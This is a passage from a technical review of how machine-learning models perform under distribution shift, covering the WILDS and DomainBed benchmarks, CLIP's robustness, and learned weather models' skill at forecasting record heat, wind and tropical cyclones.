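|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify land use from satellites (worst region) | Years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete program code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Predict readmission within 15 days | Years from 2014 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Predict death in hospital | Years from 2014 | 90.9% | 72.9% |
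| Identify the topic of a news headline | Years after 2015 | 79.4% | 70.4% |

The scores are accuracies, except for predicting deaths in hospital. That score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing would score 50%.

The measured drop in performance under a shift depends on what the score on the shifted data is compared with. In one WILDS dataset, models learn to find heads of wheat in pictures of European fields and are then tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on the new fields might do worse there. To remove this effect, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of old and new fields and tested both models on the new ones. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the shift accounts for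 about 14 points. Only some of the ten WILDS datasets had enough new data for such a comparison.

A dataset of police stops in New York shows why the comparison is needed. Models that predicted whether a stopped pedestrian carried a weapon were much less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not narrow the gaps. Koh and colleagues think the records for those groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing, and they left the dataset out of WILDS.

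They also left out shifts that caused little harm. On a large set of driving videos, models that recognised the kinds of object in a picture performed almost as well when the weather, time and place changed. Several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews had only modest effects. For *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues also chose only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. Neither benchmark can therefore show how often a change of place or date damages a model, although people sometimes quote the average drop as if it could. The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives that average as 20%, but the scores for the six tasks with a single cut-off date give a drop of about 11.5 points, or 15% of the original scores.

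Models do not always get steadily worse as the test data gets more recent. Models trained to predict a pupil's gender from American yearbook photographs taken before 1970 did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Shifts can also combine. In the satellite images, accuracy differed between regions only when the images came from later years.

### Whether special training methods help

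By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training models to stay accurate when the data shifts. Most use data from several domains (sources such as hospitals or drawing styles) and look for something that stays constant across them. CORAL trains a network to give its features the same averages and correlations in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation tries to find a representation on which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to the domain with the largest error.

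Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight domain generalization methods with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) under identical conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. In each run they trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, and they trained 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best of the eight methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of three rules for choosing a method's settings.

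Results on WILDS and Wild-Time were similar, with some exceptions. One WILDS task, detecting abusive comments, is scored by accuracy on comments about the demographic group the model handles worst. Group DRO raised this score from 56% to 70%. The training data already included a small number of comments about that group, so giving them more weight could help, as the theory of reweighting suggests. In Wild-Time, updating a model year by year raised its accuracy at classifying scientific preprints using their titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, but all four updating methods did much worse than plain training at predicting deaths in hospital.

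Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz probably have the best explanation, which is that each method assumes something specific stays constant, and nobody can check that assumption before seeing the new domain. This agrees with the impossibility theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another cause, which is that the extra penalties in these methods raise the error on the training domains.

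DomainBed scores have since risen a great deal. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) attributes the improvement to methods that start from models pretrained on huge collections of web data. Researchers dispute whether the test domains are still unfamiliar to those models.

### Cues that only happen to go with the label

One proposed cause of these failures is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. For example, a network may recognise an animal by its usual background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, describes the problem in several fields. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that networks favour easy features, such as texture, over the features that define an object.

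Colored MNIST, a dataset in DomainBed, illustrates the mechanism. The model has to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the digits deliberately have the wrong label. Each digit is also red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
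|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 85% | 10% |

Empirical risk minimisation picks colour, exactly as it is supposed to. The reversal in the test set is a concept shift.

More data of the same kind would only reinforce the colour rule. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the effect of adding one more training set. When colour and label agreed in 70% of the added examples, the worst result stayed far below the typical one. When colour mostly indicated the opposite label, the gap shrank sharply. The third claim attributes such failures to isolated examples, but here the remedy was more isolated examples, from a setting where the shortcut did not work.

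### Equal scores, different behaviour

The other proposed cause is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term for a training procedure that can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently in use. In shortcut learning the training data favour the wrong rule, but in an underspecified problem they do not favour any of the rules, so accidents such as the random starting weights can determine which one the developers get. Breiman made a similar observation in 2001.

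The tumour task in WILDS tests models on images from a new hospital, which stains and photographs tissue differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of model on this task in *Accuracy on the Line*. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

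Scores on other datasets vary much less between repeated runs. Koh and colleagues found an average variation of 2.6 points with the shift and 2.0 without it, leaving out two tasks with unusually small test groups. They suggest that it may have helped to have many training domains and to choose settings on data from a domain used for neither training nor testing. A hospital can easily do the latter by trying candidate models on records from another hospital that supplied no training data.

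### Accuracy on the line

Although equal scores can hide such differences, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy before a shift closely tracked accuracy after it in most of the other cases they tested. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy before. They stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. For most shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. On the usual measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, the line's fit was 0.996 for the original and repeated ImageNet tests across 219 models, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years across 162.

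The line lies below the line of equal accuracy, so models do lose accuracy on the shifted data, but the loss is predictable from their accuracy on the original data. Using a larger model, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line, not off it. The upper bounds of Ben-David and colleagues give no reason to expect this pattern.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which the data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each label. A shift moves the clusters closer together and also displaces them in a random direction chosen independently of the models. When the data have many variables, the random displacement hardly affects any given model, so all of them lose accuracy in the same way. If the distance between the clusters shrinks to 0.7 times its original value and their width stays the same, a model with 97.7% accuracy drops to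 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%. The better model loses less, as in the repeated ImageNet test.

The explanation also predicts where the line should fail, and Miller and colleagues found several failures:

- The tumour models formed no line at all.
- When they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the fit was only 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of correlations as the pictures themselves gave 0.93.
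- On photographs from wildlife cameras, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on the wildlife pictures alone.

Colored MNIST must also break the linear pattern, because a model that relies more on colour scores higher in training and lower in the test, where the link between colour and label is reversed. The pattern therefore holds for many common shifts but is unreliable when the link between a cue and the label may reverse.

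### Models above the line

If most models lie on one line, a robust model is one that lies above it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls the height above the line effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy that the line predicts from the accuracy before it

For the repeated ImageNet test, Recht and colleagues' fitted line is

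new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points, without stretched scales. A model with 75% on the old test should therefore get about 63% on the new one. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Effective robustness can rise even when a model gets worse. Suppose a model scores 75% on the original test set and 63% on the shifted one, and someone replaces half of its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 categories. Its scores fall to about 37.6% and 31.6%. The formula predicts a shifted score of 21.5% for a model that scores 37.6% on the original set, so the model appears to have gained 10 points of effective robustness. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* also requires that a change raise accuracy on the shifted data. Few of its 204 models met both conditions, and none met both by a wide margin.

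In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a set of models trained to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. The CLIP models lost about 6 points on the repeated ImageNet test, where most earlier models lost about 12, and they scored well above the line on sketches and on objects in unusual positions. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately.

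Fang and colleagues first tested the effect of captions. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained some models on the pictures with this text and others on the same pictures with the usual category labels. Both kinds fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP. In a second experiment, they used about 15 million varied Flickr pictures. A CLIP model trained on the pictures and their text scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. Another model learned from the pictures alone, then trained briefly on the 11% whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with about the same effective robustness.

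They also ruled out the wording of the category names given to CLIP and its training by comparing pairs. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset leaves a model on the same line, so size alone was not the cause either. The variety of the pictures was the remaining explanation.

*DINOv3* fits this conclusion, since its models also learned without captions. They scored 13 points higher than their predecessor on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, and 10 points higher on artistic renditions. They roughly matched the best models trained with captions on several of the shifted tests.

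These results weaken the fourth claim, at least for pictures. Years of work on methods to make models more robust had little effect on these tests, and a broader collection of data then halved the loss on one of them without anyone having to write down a mechanism. The results also weaken the third claim, because a picture with a caption is still an isolated example.

### Whether the models had already seen the test

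Critics can object that data from much of the web already includes sketches, odd angles and fog, so the test is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) makes this objection to DomainBed, whose rules require a test domain that is absent from the benchmark's training data but do not cover pretraining data.

The results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether CLIP is robust because its training images resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed from the training set every image that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than models trained on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed all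 drawings, paintings and other renditions, leaving 57 million natural photographs. CLIP models trained only on those photographs did much worse on renditions.

The two results are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen sketches of some kind, but not a near copy of each test sketch, so it has not simply memorised the answers. Teterwak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about DomainBed. They divided its pictures by how well the web-trained model had already learned to match each one with its label. Recent methods did very well on the pictures it had learned well, but every method did poorly on the rest. Some of the pictures in the second group may just be hard, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment with renditions.

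A model can be robust because it generalises or because its training data left little out. The difference hardly matters to somebody who wants a reliable product, but it matters a great deal for the critics' examples. Developers can always collect more sketches, but they cannot collect records of a kind of market crash or heatwave that has never happened.

### Tables of records

Banks and hospitals mostly use tabular data, in which each case is a row of numbers and categories. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers on distribution shift had paid little attention to such data. It provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance and health care. Accuracies before and after the shift again followed a linear trend, and accuracy dropped more where the frequency of the outcomes had changed more.

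For their collection WhyShift (2023), Jiashuo Liu and colleagues used about 86,000 model configurations to study five tabular datasets. They found that the most common kind of shift was a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. This does not necessarily contradict the TableShift result, because label shift also changes that relation, as in the hospital example.

Concept shift is probably common in tables because a row omits so much. A photograph of a cow usually contains everything needed to recognise the cow, but two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn very different amounts in California and Puerto Rico for reasons the columns do not record. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes such shifts to confounding, or unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. More rows from California would not help, because a developer needs either outcomes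 from Puerto Rico or the missing columns. This supports the complaint about missing context, although the row lacks a variable and not necessarily a connection to other rows.

Some of these changes follow a trend that a model could learn. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) presents a network trained on simulated tables whose underlying relations change over time, so that it can infer the direction of change from the dated rows of a real table. This can work for gradual drift, but earlier rows show no trend that would predict an abrupt change, such as a new treatment.

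### Language models

Yao and colleagues cite a finding by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues that language models also predict text less well when it was written after their training period, and that their predictions get worse as the text gets newer.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI repeated Recht's experiment for arithmetic. They wrote about a thousand new school problems to match GSM8K, a popular test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, partly because they seem to have memorised old ones, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped. The same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added a remark to such problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. This is clear brittleness, since a person would ignore the remark. However, the models in both studies are now old, and their successors are far better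 at mathematics.

Earlier exposure is a worse problem for text than for pictures because old test questions and their answers circulate on the web, and few developers publish their training data. Fresh questions prevent a model from reproducing copied answers, but they do not make the type of question new, just as removing near copies did not make sketches new to CLIP.

### What separate examples cannot test

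Nearly all these benchmarks score one example at a time. A mistake about one photograph has no effect on the next, so the scores don't measure how errors accumulate. Koh and colleagues also say they left out every setting in which the data depend on the model, such as recommendation systems and fraud detection, where criminals adapt to what the detector catches. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence for the first of the four claims but provide almost none about the second. They also provide little evidence about mechanistic models, because there are no known equations for tasks such as recognising a cow in a photograph.

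The code-completion test involves sequences, but it is open-loop, because a human programmer wrote all the words before the one the model has to predict. The 67.9% in the table therefore does not measure how well a tool would continue after its own mistakes.

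## Weather forecasting tests beyond the training record

Unlike most image and table benchmarks, weather forecasting lets researchers compare learned models with strong mechanistic ones. Forecasting centres have solved the equations of atmospheric motion for decades, so researchers can start both kinds of model from the same day and compare their forecasts with what happened. Weather forecasts are also rollouts, so they can show how errors accumulate.

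### How the forecasts work

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model. A computer then advances this state in small time steps by solving the equations of motion. The usual benchmark is the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

A learned forecast normally starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. The network receives the state of the global atmosphere, outputs the state 6 to 24 hours later, and forecasts further ahead by rollout. It trains on about 40 years of reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with one fixed version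 of the physical model. A training example therefore pairs the weather of the whole planet at one moment with the weather some hours later, which is very different from the isolated labelled example in the critics' third claim.

ECMWF's HRES is a single forecast, with one temperature for each place and time. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different states or differ in some other way. The share of members that predict an event is used as its probability. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members. Among the learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi give single forecasts, while GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce ensembles.

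Learned models forecast ordinary weather very well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 comparisons, cites findings that GraphCast outperformed HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures and GenCast outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. According to an older estimate, skilful forecasts of this kind would require about 10³⁰ years of data.

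Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models are accurate partly because their training data leave out fast variables. They trained networks on a simulated system with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks that received all the variables at short intervals. Errors in the fast variables grow quickly and spread to the slow ones, and a network that never represents the fast variables avoids this.

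Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but its version with 1-hour steps does so for only 2.0 days. This fits the second claim, that accuracy falls further where errors accumulate. It is harder to reconcile with the third, because in the simulation the networks with more context made worse forecasts.

### Removing the strongest storms

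To find out whether a model can predict something it has never seen, researchers can delete every example of it and train the model again. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early learned model that is relatively cheap to train. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

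- all the data;
- the data without any moment at which air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals somewhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and the pressure in all 20 fell below 970 hectopascals. Each network forecast each cyclone from 51 slightly different starting states.

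One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. The networks trained on all the data, and those trained without a random quarter of it, predicted a Category 5 storm in almost all their forecasts, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. None of their forecasts showed the pressure falling below 980 hectopascals in five days.

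Results for the other storms were similar. When the forecast started after a cyclone had already become strong, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

The design rules out several other explanations. Having less data was not the cause, because removing a random quarter of the data did no harm. Low pressure was not new to the networks either, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hectopascals and remained in the training data. Those storms draw their energy from a different process and evidently were no substitute for the ones removed. The loss function can't explain the gap, because all 25 networks trained with the same one.

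Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law that links wind to pressure around a cyclone. The forecasts violated it near the storm's centre whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones, so the violation was probably not the main cause of the failure.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better. They predicted that every test cyclone in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hectopascals. In the western Pacific, they performed about as well as the networks trained on all the data on 3 of 13 cyclones. They had applied some of what they learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to those in another.

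This is strong evidence for the first claim, at least for FourCastNet. The failure would also be hard to notice in advance, because the networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others on average global weather, weak cyclones and cyclone tracks. But the experiment tests only a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, and a real surprise might exceed the strongest known storm by only a little. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share the weakness, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme.

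Messori and colleagues recall a similar result from 2019, when Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori trained a network on Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection. The network reproduced the attractor almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very badly on any part they removed from the training data.

### Rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, as much as it usually gets in a year and a half (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three learned models handled the storm. The rainfall was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, predicted it up to eight days ahead.

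Sun and colleagues attribute the success to similar storms elsewhere in the world and call this kind of transfer translocation, as opposed to extrapolation. This explanation fits the transfer of cyclones between oceans. Record-breaking weather in one place may therefore be a poor test of extrapolation, because a global model may have been trained on the same kind of weather elsewhere.

### Records at single locations

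A single storm is weak evidence about forecasts in general, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the heat, cold and wind records set in 2020. They divided the land outside Antarctica into cells a quarter of a degree wide. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it was above the highest in ERA5 for the same cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and they defined cold and wind records in the same way. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

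Only about one in 1,100 cases was a heat record, so the records hardly affect an average score. They are also far from independent, since a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days.

Across all cases, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all forecast ranges, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018 and in most climate zones.

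They concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and that physical equations have no such cap. They expected learned ensembles to have the same problem. If they are right, their results support the first claim and the demand for mechanistic models. Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation.

### Why a good average misses extremes

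Both replies begin with the loss function. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know two days ahead, a town's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and that the record is 41 °C. A model that minimises its expected squared error will forecast the average, 40 °C, which is below the record even though the town has a 40% chance of breaking it.

The table compares this forecast with three others. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if not. The tail score also accounts for how hot it gets. Lower is better in every column.

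| Forecast | Squared error, record days only | Squared error, all days | Brier score, all days | Tail score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 °C | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Always 44 °C | 2 | 24 | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| One of the five values at random | 18 | 16 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| An ensemble of all five values (average 40 °C) | 10 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Someone who looks only at the record days will prefer the forecaster who always predicts 44 °C, even though that forecaster is the worst of the four over all days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If users judge forecasts only on events that turned out to be extreme, forecasters gain by exaggerating.

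Selecting days by how hot they turned out also makes the errors of a good forecast grow with the margin by which the record is broken. On days above 41 °C, the average temperature is 43 °C, so a forecast of 40 °C is 3 degrees too low. On days above 43 °C, the same forecast is 4 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that even an ideal forecast of the average is too low on days selected by such a threshold, and that raising the threshold can never reduce the shortfall. Growing underprediction is therefore expected with or without a soft cap.

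A proper score removes the incentive to exaggerate. On average, a forecaster gets the best result by stating the true probabilities, as the ensemble of five values does here. The score must also cover all days, so that false alarms count as well as missed records. The tail score in the table is

S = ∫ [F(z) − I(z)]² dz

over all temperatures z above the record. F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will not exceed z, and I(z) is 1 if the actual temperature did not exceed z and 0 if it did. On a day without a record, S still penalises any probability that the forecast gave to one. Its full name is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score.

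Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma, so they also counted false alarms and compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on days when both had predicted a record. HRES still performed better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES does better on records because it is a single possible course of the weather, not an average. But HRES must have had some other advantage too, because in the table a value picked at random does worse than the average even on record days. The same is true of any distribution if the random forecast has no further information.

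### Which data count as the truth

For temperature, much of that advantage probably came from the data used to check the forecasts. No instrument measures the temperature of a grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the analyses it starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and checked every model against both. The table gives the typical errors, in degrees, of two-day forecasts for the 2020 heat records in ERA5.

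| Data used for checking | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| HRES's own analyses | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES outperforms GraphCast by 0.87 to 1.42 when HRES is checked against its own analyses and GraphCast against ERA5. GraphCast is clearly better when both are checked against ERA5, but HRES outperforms all three learned models just as clearly when they are all checked against HRES's analyses. The same reversal appears across all days, not only records.

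Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for daily use against HRES's analyses, and HRES still performed better. This version of GraphCast had extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. It underpredicted record extremes that were in its own training data, so a lack of similar examples cannot be the only cause.

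The result for wind is harder to attribute to the choice of dataset, because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records under every combination of the two datasets. When ERA5 was used throughout, the HRES error was 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 for the learned models. However, the learned models had smaller errors against ERA5 on days when both they and HRES had forecast a record.

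### Ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with each other, which avoided the problem of comparing an average with a single run. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble had predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. For London on 19 July 2022, during a record heatwave, every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool even 12 hours ahead.

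Much of the ensemble's problem is that its members are too similar to one another and tend to be too cool. Forecasting centres routinely correct such faults with simple statistics. When Wessel and colleagues made these corrections using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the share of missed records fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned ensembles.

The learned models still outperform the adjusted ECMWF ensemble on the Brier score, which also counts false alarms. For heat records three days ahead, the adjustment improved ECMWF's score by 14%, while GenCast scored 21% better than the unadjusted ensemble and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better. The adjusted ensemble is the fairer comparison, and the learned models' advantage over it is much smaller.

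The results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. These figures use HRES's analyses, on which both learned ensembles had received extra training. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles again had better Brier scores for records, by 7–19%. Even so, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. A forecast for a whole grid cell probably misses many local peaks, whichever system produces it.

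Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the record by comparing four learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022, using a grid with cells 1.5 degrees wide. They measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum at that place. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' tail scores were 18–34% better than ECMWF's just beyond the old heat record and 55–62% better two units beyond it. Their advantage grew with the margin, whereas a soft cap would be expected to shrink it.

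The score covers all days, and most of the learned ensemble's growing advantage at large margins came from days without such a record. ECMWF's ensemble assigned about eight times too much probability to heat records of more than two units. Only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and in those cases WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than ECMWF's. The learned ensemble was therefore better at avoiding false predictions of extreme heat, which is useful but is not evidence of extrapolation.

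The two replies also seem to disagree about ECMWF's ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many extreme ones. They checked the forecasts against different data and used different grids and margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned models' growing advantage may come from differences between the climates of ERA5 and ECMWF's newer model. When checked against HRES's analyses, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than ECMWF's just beyond the heat record, although most did better further beyond it.

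Cold records are better evidence of skill on the extremes themselves. In the 203 cases more than two units beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's tail score for forecasts made two days ahead was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

For wind, the results get worse further beyond the record and further ahead in time. Just beyond the record and two days ahead, three of the four learned ensembles had tail scores 16–19% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble. At two units beyond the record and ten days ahead, two of those three scored about 5% worse than ECMWF's. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse even at the record. The replies therefore refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast local records, but Zhang and colleagues still have a reasonable case on extreme wind.

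### Storm tracks and storm strength

The same weakness in wind appears in forecasts of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 2025, they scored position forecasts for 41 storms. For about 90% of these storms, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the true positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. For storms from 2021 to 2023, earlier learned models beat ECMWF's ensemble less often, with GenCast ahead for 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 for 58%.

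FGN and GenCast, however, tended to predict peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of the learned ensembles was not fully reliable either. The weak winds may be partly due to the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Both models had further training on HRES analyses, which contain stronger winds, but their predicted storms were still about as strong as those in ERA5.

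The findings of Chalumeau and colleagues are consistent with the removal experiment. FGN and GenCast had trained on decades of strong cyclones, so the forecasts for 2025 show how well the models predict new storms of a kind already in their training data.

Learned models also predicted position better than strength for a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022. Messori and colleagues report that temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's position and timing better than physics-based models did, but they did not reproduce the sudden drop in temperature.

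Learned models can handle some rare events well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, sorted 104 typhoons by the shape of their tracks. Compared with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller for the 83 ordinary typhoons and 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the 7 that travelled in a loop, the rarest group, its errors were 32.9% smaller. The two rarer groups are small, but the results suggest that the kind of motion affects the model's relative accuracy more than how often that motion occurs.

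### What the models had already seen

A record-breaking weather event tests extrapolation only if the model's training data included nothing like it. An obvious check is whether that data extends past the years used to define the record.

| Study and model | Years that define the record | Last year of training data | Year tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Pangu-Weather, FuXi | 1979–2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
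| Zhang and colleagues: GraphCast | 1979–2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Zhang and colleagues: operational GraphCast | 1979–2017 | 2021 | 2020 |
| Wessel and colleagues: WeatherNext 2 | 1979–2017 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues: all four ensembles | 1979–2021 | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 |

Some of the 2020 records used to test GraphCast may have been lower than temperatures in its training data from 2018 or 2019. In Wessel's test, WeatherNext 2's training data similarly included four years that were not used to define the records. Neither overlap changes the main results. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for 2018 with a version of GraphCast trained only on data up to 2017, and WeatherNext 2 also beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records when Van Velthoven and colleagues counted records up to 2021.

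A more serious problem is that all three studies define records separately for each place and month. A record high for January may be cooler than an ordinary July day there, and far cooler than an ordinary day in the Sahara. Zhang and colleagues treat any value outside a cell's own past range as out-of-distribution. But Sun and colleagues point out that learned weather models often scale their inputs by worldwide averages, and these models can apply what they learn in one place to another, as they do for cyclones in different oceans. Much of the dispute about records may therefore concern weather that is new to a place but similar to training data from other places or months.

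The removal experiment is different because it deletes strong cyclones everywhere in the tropics. No one appears to have run a similar experiment on a global ensemble model yet. Wessel and colleagues list such experiments as future work and say that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

The closest equivalents are tests of models that generate possible extremes instead of forecasting the global atmosphere. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (the StormGen study, 2026) describes a rainfall model trained without 96 of the most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. For each period, the model then generated 32 possible storms from the initial rainfall and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. In *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025), researchers trained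 a model on 36 years of a long climate simulation and compared the heat extremes it generated with those in 660 years they had held back.

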